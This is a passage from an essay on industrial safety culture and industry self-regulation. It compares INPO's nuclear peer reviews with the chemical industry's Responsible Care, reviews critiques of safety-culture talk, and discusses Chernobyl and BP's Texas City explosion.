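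After the visit, INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 4 (significant operational problems). INPO doesn't publish the rating, and it usually leaves out the plant's name when it passes on lessons to other plants. This secrecy prevents people who live beside a plant from finding out that it got a 4. But it also makes it easier for staff to show the visitors what is wrong, for the same reason that workers report more mistakes when they don't expect punishment.

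The utility's chief executive receives the findings personally. Claims Journal reports that every chief executive must also attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, where those with weak plants explain to their peers what went wrong and what they are doing about it. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," said Michael Morris, who was chairman of American Electric Power, which ran dozens of power plants. He said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

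A bad rating can also cost a utility money. The utilities insure their reactors through a collective company, which considers the rating when it sets premiums. This partly solves the insurer's problem with rare disasters, because engineers who have spent five weeks inside a plant can form a reasonable opinion of its risk.

If a plant still doesn't improve, INPO can push for a shutdown. World Nuclear News reports that INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut down plants, or delay starting them up, until they had fixed particular safety problems. INPO can also share its assessment of a plant with the regulator, the NRC. It had done so twice by the time King and Lenox wrote, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

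### How much of the improvement was due to INPO

In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63% of the electricity it could have produced in a year. By 2010 the figure was around 91%. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of what it had been. Ellis gave these figures as evidence for INPO's approach.

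The improvement was large, but it's hard to tell how much of it INPO caused. Every nuclear utility belonged, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The government became stricter at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the growth in regulation and enforcement after the accident, and traces any nuclear safety culture to protesters, who had to learn enough engineering and law to identify each plant's specific faults. Utilities also had a financial motive, because a reactor sells more electricity when it doesn't shut down unexpectedly.

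None of Ellis's figures measures the chance of a meltdown either. By 2002 corrosion had eaten most of the way through the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, even though both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years.

### The gorilla in the closet

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) was the first detailed account of how American nuclear plants changed after Three Mile Island. The title refers to Rees's argument that each utility's future depended on how the others ran their reactors. He called the result "communitarian regulation", in which the members of an industry hold one another to common standards.

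Rees thought that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but that it had unusual advantages, which King and Lenox summarise. It had few members, and they hardly competed with one another because their prices were regulated. It was also backed by the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC could punish a utility that ignored its peers, and it audited the whole scheme from outside.

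People in the industry tend to play down the threat of NRC action. Claims Journal, which interviewed several of them, concluded that INPO worked because of private criticism and the involvement of top executives, not because of federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment. This may well describe how the pressure feels, since a chief executive who dreads the meeting with his peers need not think about the NRC at all. But if he ignores their criticism, his peers can do only so much to him, whereas the NRC can close his plant. INPO rarely uses that threat, but this doesn't make it unimportant, just as the rarity of prosecutions doesn't mean that companies would behave the same without them.

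The NRC benefits from the arrangement too, because INPO can draw on working engineers from the whole industry, more than most regulators could hire. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, called INPO a great success but said it complements government regulation rather than replacing it. The two bodies still work closely together, and both prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

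INPO also has critics who think it goes too far. The blogger Devanney calls it a monopoly controlled by the big utilities, obsessed with paperwork and indifferent to cost, and says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. He has a point about the incentives, since companies that fear a disaster at another company's plant will readily demand precautions they don't have to pay for. But letting plants choose their inspectors would probably be worse, because the weakest plants would look for the most lenient one.

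### A club for the whole world

Chernobyl showed utilities that an accident abroad could threaten them too. In May 1989 about 140 delegates from 29 countries met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The hosts were Lord Marshall, chairman of Britain's largest electricity utility, and Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy. Fear of another accident had brought together companies and governments from both sides of the Cold War.

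WANO uses peer reviews like INPO's. It carried out the first in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary, but didn't require its members to accept them until 2006. By 2010 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one. Unlike INPO, WANO has no regulator behind it with power over all its members, because no international body can order a reactor to close. A utility that ignores WANO risks action only from its national regulator, and some national regulators are weak.

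### Reactors that had to compete

If Rees was right that limited competition helped INPO, more competition should have hurt it. Competition increased in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when many US states deregulated their electricity markets. Until then, utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. Under deregulation, 48 of the country's 103 reactors went to independent companies that had to sell their power at market prices.

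Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. Vicki Bier, who studied the question for the NRC, thought it was too soon to say what would happen. In edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, she warned that one serious accident anywhere would be disastrous for the whole industry.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation. Anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new NRC rule, should have affected both groups, so a difference that appeared after the sales was probably due to the sales. She found that the sold reactors generated considerably more electricity, yet had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions and fewer serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation.

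Her explanation is that competition made unsafe events more expensive. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so in a competitive market its owner lost a large profit each day it was shut down. Under the old system, a utility could recover its costs from customers, so it had less reason to care about shutdowns.

The improvement is uncertain. Hausman acknowledges that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied in the same issue of the journal. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse.

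Limited competition may therefore matter less than Rees thought, at least for a scheme that has already run for twenty years. But market forces alone may not have been enough. The NRC still regulated the sold reactors, and Hausman thinks the result depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. She also warns that the result might not hold for a plant about to close for good, since its owner has no future profits to protect.

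### Bhopal, and a scheme without inspectors

In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and poisonous gas spread over the city at night. Gunningham and colleagues put the number of deaths at 2,000 to 3,000. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give 20,000 in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, presumably because they include later deaths from injuries.

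Other chemical companies suffered for it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, finds that associations impose them only in industries the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

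The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989. It had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, covering process safety, pollution, employees' health, transport, customers and relations with neighbours. Every member company had to sign up.

Unlike INPO, the association didn't inspect anyone. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The codes required certain practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

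The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so. It relied on meetings, where the better companies could help or embarrass the worse ones. One board member described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took it partly because antitrust law often stops competitors from penalising one another.

### Whether members polluted less

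Most chemical companies never joined Responsible Care, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox used the emissions data that factories had to report to the federal government to track 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then worked out how much a facility of a given size, making a given kind of product, would normally emit, and compared each facility's actual emissions with that amount.

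The firms that joined were bigger and better known than the rest, as the theory of shared reputation predicts. They also polluted more for their size and sector, which fits adverse selection, although a heavy polluter might also join because it wants help improving. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

This second result is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others and so looked dirtier than they were. The safest reading is that the programme didn't make its members improve faster than other companies.

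The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by nearly half, and the decline sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to the companies that stayed out. But it may also have relieved the pressure on members, since a badge that every member can display makes dirty companies harder to tell from clean ones.

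Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to account for companies choosing whether to join the programme. If dirty companies join because they find it hard to clean up, a simple comparison will make the programme look responsible for pollution that would have happened anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons a company might join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of their paper, gives an example. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, so it joins, which makes its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to conditions there. The researchers could then see whether plants like the one in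 Louisiana got cleaner. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. That assumption is doubtful, but if plants do share lessons, the error should make members look cleaner.

In the published version, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. The earlier version used a smaller sample and found no effect on average, though in some tests it found an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to the plant's workforce. The size of the increase therefore depends a good deal on the method, but neither version found that members cut their pollution more than similar plants.

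### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had more of these accidents than non-members, about 1.6 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.1, but their plants were also more hazardous. The researchers again looked for a reason to join that was unrelated to accidents, and chose a federal rule that forced some companies to cut certain air pollutants. Joining took less extra work for these companies because the rule already required part of what the code did, and cutting the pollutants shouldn't have prevented explosions. With this correction, membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year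 per 100 plants, or 69.3%.

The figure is less reliable than it looks. It is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. It also implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. For process safety accidents and those involving breaches of the code, the model implies a rate of 6.70 without the programme, which is higher than its rate for all accidents. That is impossible, because these accidents are a subset of the total.

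When the researchers instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This estimate is more believable, though matching can't account for unrecorded differences. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but the 69.3% figure doesn't reliably show how many.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme reduced accidents but not pollution because accidents cost companies more and are cheaper to prevent. A company can prevent some accidents by getting its senior managers to pay attention, which the annual report and meetings with other chief executives encouraged. Workers cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt, and the company saves on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and much of the pollution in these studies was legal, so a company had little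 to gain by reducing it. If this is right, Responsible Care worked by reminding managers who already had reasons to act, as the news of other companies' fines did.

### What INPO had that Responsible Care lacked

Both schemes brought chief executives together and let them embarrass the laggards. At INPO's meetings, they discussed ratings from people who had spent weeks inside one another's plants, whereas chemical executives had mainly what each company had written about itself. They could do little to shame a competitor that reported everything was going well.

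INPO could also penalize a poor performer through the company's insurance or by reporting it to the NRC. The chemical association could only expel a member, which would have cost the association that member's dues and left the dirty plant running.

INPO could more easily be strict because it did no public relations work. Ellis told the oil spill commission that it "specifically, legally and philosophically" could not advocate for the industry. The chemical association, by contrast, was founded in the nineteenth century to protect its members from harmful regulation, and lobbying remained a large part of its job. King and Lenox observe that the chemical companies shared a reputation, and that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of what companies do.

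Some of the difference may be due to the industries rather than the schemes. A government might respond to a meltdown by closing every reactor, but it would be very unlikely to respond to a chemical accident by closing every chemical plant, because too many other businesses depend on them. So a chemical company had less to fear from a competitor's accident than a nuclear utility did. There were also about 1,500 chemical firms and only 26 nuclear utilities. With just two schemes to compare, nobody can say exactly how much each difference mattered.

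The chemical industry eventually moved towards outside checks. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at chemical plants, dates compulsory independent certification to 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says that a federal report gave his research with Lenox some of the credit for improving the programme. He thinks effective programmes need impartial evaluation and outside pressure to discipline their members, from either the threat of government regulation or campaigning groups.

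INPO has become the usual model for people who want other industries to police themselves, including some who have proposed a similar body for AI companies. After Deepwater Horizon, Reilly's commission considered it for offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal liked the idea but doubted that oil companies could copy INPO closely. Oil companies outnumbered nuclear utilities, their rigs moved around, and there was often more than one right way to drill a well, which would make it harder for visiting engineers to agree on what was wrong. The companies also worried about revealing their technology to competitors and breaking antitrust law if their executives acted together.

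## The view that safety culture is mostly talk

Sceptics think that much of the change was in how companies talked. They question the assumption, shared by explanations based on money, law and pressure from other companies, that industry really became more careful. For *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Silbey searched newspapers, magazines, scholarly journals and law reviews for the phrase "safety culture" and close variants. She found no uses before 1980, about 570 in the 1990s and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007.

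Some of that growth may only reflect databases holding more articles from recent years. But the talk clearly came after industry had begun to change. Shell's injury rate had been improving since 1986, and the nuclear utilities had founded INPO in 1979. These dates count against both the view that the talk caused the improvement and the view that only the talk changed.

### Whose attitude is the problem?

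Silbey mainly objects that writers who promote safety culture hardly ever mention power or conflict, and tend to assume that everyone in a company wants safety and will cooperate to get it. Suppose a refinery is short of operators, and hiring four more would cost $400,000 a year. The manager who does without them stays within his budget, while the operators work long shifts for weeks and might be killed if one of them falls asleep. If the company responds with a campaign about staying alert, it is treating a disagreement over staffing as a fault in the workers' attitude.

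Something similar happened after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. According to Silbey, BP's own inquiry named worker fatigue as a root cause. An independent panel objected that the fatigue came from management's policy of using routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

The panel's report uses the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, and Silbey treats it as the most extreme example of this kind of talk. But the panel held BP's board responsible and criticised underfunding, so people can evidently talk about culture at length without blaming the workforce. Silbey accepts that such talk need not focus on workers, though she thinks it often does.

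One of Silbey's other examples is weak. After a rail crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people in 1988, the judge who led the inquiry called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime. She says he aimed these recommendations at the labourers, but managers decide all of those things.

Bhopal is a much better example. Days after the leak in December 1984, well before INSAG took up the term, a spokesman for the Chemical Manufacturers Association attributed such accidents to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. He cited "buckle up" campaigns as evidence of the American attitude. He was using culture to explain why an American company's disaster could not happen in America. Eight months later he was proved wrong, when Union Carbide had a similar accident at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. OSHA, which had earlier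 found the plant in good working order, now found hundreds of longstanding violations and said the accident had been "waiting to happen".

### Talk of culture and the retreat of the state

Silbey also argues that, from the nineteenth century, industrial countries gradually stopped asking which careless individual had caused an injury and spread the cost through workers' compensation, insurance and regulation. Insurers and unions then had reasons to prevent accidents. From the 1980s, American governments and courts weakened this system, and people began talking about safety culture as it declined. She thinks the decline and the talk of safety culture suited each other, because both make individuals responsible for managing risk, but she does not claim that one caused the other.

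Her argument fits the United States better than it fits Europe. Britain made safety cases compulsory for oil platforms in 1992, when the idea of a safety culture was spreading, and this gave the regulator more to challenge. INSAG didn't offer culture as a substitute for law either. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), INSAG's second report on the disaster, says that a safety culture starts with a country's nuclear safety law and calls for a strong, independent regulator with enforcement powers.

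Labour critics made a version of this criticism before the term "safety culture" existed. In the debate over the Robens report, Kinnersly called the idea that employers and workers share an interest in safety a "dangerous myth", and DuPont's Dutch staff complained that the company bought goggles when it should have redesigned machines. Critics had a new reason to worry about culture programmes, which often ask workers to take personal responsibility for safety even though workers can't order physical changes such as a new staircase.

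Silbey adds that American workers have lost much of their ability to object, since fewer of them belong to unions. A union representative who reports a sticking relief valve risks his job less than a lone worker would. Silbey also cites research from 1992 that found more accidents and safety violations where companies had outsourced work. A contractor's employees may know the plant less well, and they have more to lose by annoying the client.

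The critics are right that a culture programme can shift blame downwards, but that doesn't mean every programme does. Dekker and Nyce (2014) describe crew resource management, a kind of training used in aviation and healthcare, as an attempt to move decision-making power down the hierarchy. When first officers learn to challenge captains and captains learn to listen, the first officers gain power in the cockpit.

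### Perrow and accidents that come with the design

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a different objection in 1984, arguing that some technologies will have serious accidents whatever the people running them believe, because of how their parts fit together. Silbey summarises the two features Perrow held responsible.

Perrow traces some disasters to two properties of the plant itself. One is complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that people don't expect and can often observe only indirectly. The other is tight coupling, where one thing leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few ways to recover. On a car assembly line, workers can see that a welding machine has failed and stop the line. In a reactor, a stuck valve may raise the temperature somewhere else, and operators may have only minutes to work out why from instruments that don't measure the valve itself. Small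 faults are bound to occur in any large plant. Perrow thinks that in a complex, tightly coupled one, some will eventually combine into a disaster, so "no matter how hard we try we will still have accidents". He called these "normal accidents", and his view implies that society should sometimes do without a technology instead of trying to run it more carefully.

Other researchers replied by studying organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations and attributed their success to backup systems, constant training and letting the people closest to a problem decide what to do.

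Scott Sagan tested this optimistic view on American nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. He found a series of near misses in declassified files. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris, but did not set off a nuclear explosion. The bomber was in the air because the United States kept armed planes flying as a backup in case of a surprise attack, so a safety measure against one danger had created another. Sagan also found that rivalry between military services and fear of publicity stopped people from learning from these incidents.

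Silbey concludes that only chance prevented a nuclear explosion in these crises. But she also reports that engineers had designed the bombs to survive the heat and pressure of a crash, and that feature worked at Thule. Good design therefore seems to deserve some of the credit.

Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. Suppose the world has 400 reactors. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there will be one about every two and a half years, compared with about every 25 years if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Meltdowns are "normal" in both cases, but most people would care about the difference, and better maintenance or training might be enough to get from the higher rate to the lower one.

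According to Silbey, when an organisation with the right features had an accident anyway, the optimists either blamed poor management or changed the list of features. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both sides for vague concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it always does what its designers intended, but it can still be dangerous, as the control rods at Chernobyl were.

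### Chernobyl without the broken rules

INSAG first wrote about safety culture to explain Chernobyl, but the explanation of the accident later changed. In 1986 the group relied heavily on Soviet experts. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the scientist Valery Legasov presented the official position in Vienna, saying that the reactor had weaknesses but that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned them into a disaster.

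Some people doubted this from the start. Lord Marshall, the British utility chairman who later helped to found WANO, said that a design should make the operator's job as easy as possible and that "the designer failed" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The Soviets had admitted to design flaws in their own report.

INSAG revised its account in its 1992 report, INSAG-7. The reactor had two dangerous features. First, its cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Steam absorbed fewer, so under some conditions more steam raised the power, which made more steam. The second feature, which could add to the first, was a length of graphite below the neutron-absorbing part of each control rod. When a fully withdrawn rod began to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up before it slowed down. The rods took 18 seconds to go all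 the way in. With nearly all of them withdrawn, as they were that night, an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power. INSAG thought this was probably a decisive factor in the explosion, but could not be certain.

The group also withdrew several of its accusations against the operators:

| What INSAG said in 1986 | What it said in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts. | There was no such rule. Soviet experts had mentioned one in conversation. |
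| Switching off the emergency cooling system broke the rules. | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident. |
| An automatic shutdown that the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required them to block it, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. |
| The operators ran the reactor with too few rods in reserve. | They did, but they probably didn't know the figure during the test, and nobody had told them how dangerous it was. |

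The computer that calculated the reserve of rods was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation.

The designers had less excuse. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the rods could speed up the reaction. The chief design engineer told the other plants and said he would change the design, but he didn't. He also recommended precautions for the operating instructions, but the plants never adopted them. Apparently most people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

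Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who went to prison for his part in the accident, thought INSAG was still too hard on the staff. In Nuclear Engineering International he wrote that the reactor had failed to meet more than 30 requirements of the Soviet design rules. Its instruments had given no warning, and he asked whether the operators were supposed to detect the danger "by smell, or touch". He also said they pressed the shutdown button calmly, because they had finished work. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the designers. INSAG still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot instead of stopping when the reactor was no longer in the planned state.

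### What survives of the concept

INSAG-7 kept the concept and said that safety culture had been deficient at Chernobyl and throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors.

A sceptic will find this suspicious. In 1986, poor culture was the explanation given for operators breaking the rules. By 1992, some of those rules had turned out not to exist, and poor culture was the explanation given for the behaviour of the designers and regulators. If any failure counts as a sign of bad culture, blaming culture for an accident adds little to saying that people failed to prevent it.

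Hindsight makes this problem worse. In a study of offshore oil, the National Academies note that investigators found a deficient safety culture behind both Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon disaster. But nobody holds a public inquiry into a refinery that has had no major accident. BP's workers were also tired at sites without one, so investigators who looked only at Texas City could easily have overestimated how much fatigue contributed to the explosion.

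Still, in the revised account of Chernobyl, staff at one plant discovered a dangerous defect in the rods, and three years later a crew at another plant pressed the button without understanding what it could do. The people who knew about the defect had not fixed it or made sure that everyone else understood it. Reason's informed and learning cultures are meant to prevent this kind of failure. The new facts undermine the story of reckless operators more than the concept of safety culture. They also shift blame up to designers and officials, which is the opposite of what labour critics fear.

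That defence works only if people who blame culture can say who knew about a danger, whom they told and what happened next. Even then, it doesn't show that changing the culture is the best remedy. After the accident, Soviet engineers changed the remaining reactors in ways that protect even a careless crew. They made the reactors shut down faster, reduced the effect of steam on the reaction and added a control-room display of the reserve of rods.

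### What a climate survey measures

Researchers who want something more testable than an inquiry's verdict usually measure safety climate, as Zohar did in 1980. A survey might ask workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agree that "my supervisor would stop a job that looked unsafe".

As with Zohar's factories, a site's average score describes the site as a whole only if its workers broadly agree. If half of them score it 5 and half score it 1, the site may just have one good supervisor and one bad one. The National Academies describe years of dispute over whether individual answers can represent an organisation. From 1974, some researchers treated each person's view separately, as "psychological climate".

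Most later studies, like Zohar's, link better scores to fewer accidents. Meta-analyses by Christian and colleagues (2009), Beus and colleagues (2010) and Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) combined many studies, which gives a steadier estimate than any single study.

Such estimates are usually correlations, which run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. If the correlation between climate and injury rates across 200 sites were -0.3, about 40 of the 100 sites with the better climate would have an injury rate above the median, compared with about 60 of the other 100. That difference would be useful to an insurer with thousands of customers, but a manager with one site could not conclude much from its score.

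Combining studies reduces the effect of chance, but it can't remove a flaw that most of the studies share.

### Injuries change the answers

One such flaw is reverse causation, which Zohar's study already had. Suppose a rack collapses at a well-run warehouse in January and breaks a man's leg. When a researcher visits in March, the man's workmates are angry and say that management doesn't care about safety. The researcher records a poor climate alongside an injury that the climate didn't cause.

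Measuring safety climate first and counting only later injuries gives better evidence that climate affects injuries, but it doesn't rule out other causes. If a warehouse has bad racks, workers will get hurt both before and after the survey. The earlier injuries lower the climate score, which then seems to predict the later ones, although the racks caused both. A better test would be to improve the climate at randomly chosen sites and compare their injuries with those at the other sites. California's random inspections allowed a similar comparison, but it is easier for a regulator to send an inspector than for a researcher to change what workers believe about their boss.

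The injury counts are also unreliable, because companies often supply them. Suppose workers at one factory fear their manager and report only 10 of their 30 injuries, while workers at a second factory trust their manager and report 18 of 20. The second factory is safer and has a better climate, but it records nearly twice as many injuries. Under-reporting of this kind hides a real benefit of good climate.

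Underreporting can also make a good safety culture appear to prevent injuries when it doesn't. If managers make it clear that they want good news, nervous workers may give flattering answers in the survey and keep quiet about their injuries. The site then gets a high score and a low injury rate, both false. Researchers can ask workers directly about their injuries instead of using company records, but a worker in a bad mood may give gloomier answers about both injuries and safety culture, so the two could still appear linked.

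A survey about safety may also be too narrow. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) think the idea of culture loses some of its rigour when researchers narrow it to safety. A crew might routinely skip a check because of its pay scheme or its loyalty to a foreman, and a safety questionnaire may not cover either.

### Too few disasters to learn from

Even a perfect survey could hardly show whether culture prevents disasters, because disasters are so rare. Suppose 50 chemical plants have a good safety climate and 50 have a bad one. Each good plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster every year, and each bad one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Halving the risk would be very valuable, but the hundred plants together would have only one disaster in about 13 years, and it could easily happen at a good plant. To detect the difference with reasonable confidence, researchers would need roughly 70 disasters, which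 would take nearly a thousand years.

Researchers therefore count injuries, although these are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Anderson reported in 2004 that British studies had found no significant link between how often hazardous sites had leaks and how often their workers lost time to injuries.

Leaks and other escapes of dangerous material are a better guide, because they happen more often than disasters and can lead to them. Anderson also described a study of more than 700 of them in the 1990s. Maintenance had caused 110, and in 93 of these the company had not provided adequate procedures. The other 17 happened because people hadn't followed the procedures they had. This is strong evidence for the labour critics, since a campaign to make workers follow the rules would not have prevented most of these leaks. But a company that took safety seriously would presumably have written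 proper procedures, so the same figures also support a view of safety culture that includes managers.

### Habits an inspector can check

Defenders of the concept can give up the claim that a survey predicts disasters and argue instead that culture works through habits such as reporting problems, doing maintenance on time and stopping unsafe work. INSAG had already listed visible signs of a good culture in 1991, and the IAEA's *Examples of Safety Culture Practices* (1997) added examples.

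An inspector can check each of these habits without asking what anyone believes. She can pick 20 problems that workers reported last year and count how many the company fixed. She can see how many safety valves are overdue for testing and who approved the delay. She can also ask when somebody last stopped a job for safety reasons and whether that person still works there.

These habits could prevent a disaster by getting faulty safety equipment fixed before it is needed. Suppose a technician notices that a pressure alarm is slow to respond. If she reports it and the company replaces it, the alarm will work when the pressure rises. If a maintenance crew also finds and repairs a stuck relief valve that month, the plant will have a second working protection.

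Some evidence for this comes from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist on the sceptics' side whose work Silbey draws on. She compared NASA with the American air traffic control system and found that controllers discussed even the smallest mishaps openly, in a way NASA staff did not. She also found that this openness made controllers better at noticing the system's mistakes.

People report only what they recognise as a problem. Silbey describes an oil field in California's Guadalupe Dunes that leaked for 38 years. The agencies were used to sudden spills and had no category for a slow one, so for decades people treated the leak as a normal part of the field. A count of reported spills would have missed it and made the field's safety record look excellent.

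Companies can also fake the signs of a safety culture. If managers must collect five near-miss reports a month, they will get five, but most will be about minor hazards such as spilled coffee, so an inspector has to read the reports instead of counting them.

Even if reporting, maintenance and stopping work do all the good, one reason to talk about "culture" is that these habits depend on what people expect from one another. A technician whose last three reports were ignored won't bother with a fourth, however good the form is. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, says that safety cultures develop gradually, in response to past events, leaders and the mood of the workforce. A company can buy a reporting system in a week, but people may trust it only after years of sensible responses to their reports.

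Silbey's point about power applies here. Many companies could tell every worker that he may stop an unsafe job. A permanent employee backed by a union can probably use that authority, but a contractor whose employer wants the job again next year may keep working, even if he carries a card authorizing him to stop.

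## Why safety cultures decay and what has sustained some of them

Workers may take years to trust a reporting system, and managers can lose that trust without noticing. Hudson, whose ladder describes how companies improve, says that a company slipping back keeps its values but drops its safety beliefs and practices. Every company above the pathological stage says it values safety, so a calculative company and a generative one can have much the same policy statement. They differ in their beliefs, such as whether the next accident is already on its way, and in their daily practices.

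At the proactive company whose supervisor walked round the deck looking for lifts over live gas pipes, a new manager might cancel the walks after three quiet years to save the crew an afternoon a week. The policy on the wall would still put safety first, and he would sincerely agree with it. If anyone objected, he could point to the policy, a defence Hudson calls specious.

Hudson thinks safety cultures usually decay because of success, which leads managers to conclude that the problem has gone away. Failure can also cause decay, by frightening managers into returning to old methods. Bureaucracy is also comfortable, and a calculative company's methods are easier to write down than a generative company's habits, which depend on its particular job. And if the executive who championed the change leaves, often nobody carries it on. Hudson is generalising from experience and names no company that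 slipped back, but several well-known disasters show similar kinds of decay.

### A low injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. Shortly after one o'clock the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a high-level alarm failed to go off. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had put as close as 121 feet from the drum that fed the stack.

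The CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, found that a very low injury rate had misled BP. Executives thought safety was improving, even though the refinery had three major accidents and three deaths in 2004 alone. The deaths barely affected the rate because OSHA's standard injury rate leaves deaths out, and BP's version counted a death the same as an injury.

The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003–2004, in which cost counted for half and safety for a tenth. A small process safety group tracked better measures, such as relief valve tests and equipment inspections, but these didn't affect anyone's bonus. A manager who put off testing relief valves could have improved his cost score without lowering his safety score.

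BP had plenty of warning. A 2002 study ordered by the site's new director found excellent personal safety, but also more than 80 releases of flammable hydrocarbons in two years, overdue inspections and serious concern about a major accident. A second study, in October, attributed these problems to a decade of cuts, in which maintenance spending had fallen by 41%. That month, head office in London told BP's refineries to curb spending. Engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare that year, but BP chose a cheaper option. In a 2004 article about accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, three BP engineers, including the manager of process safety at Texas City, warned that counting days off work was not a good guide to process safety. People at BP understood the problem, but they didn't control the budget.

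The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It too concluded that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for good process safety, and warned that after a long time without an accident "people can forget to be afraid."

The CSB blamed cost-cutting outright, while the Baker panel said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety. Both could be right, because a company can cut every budget by a quarter without anyone deciding to make a particular valve less safe.

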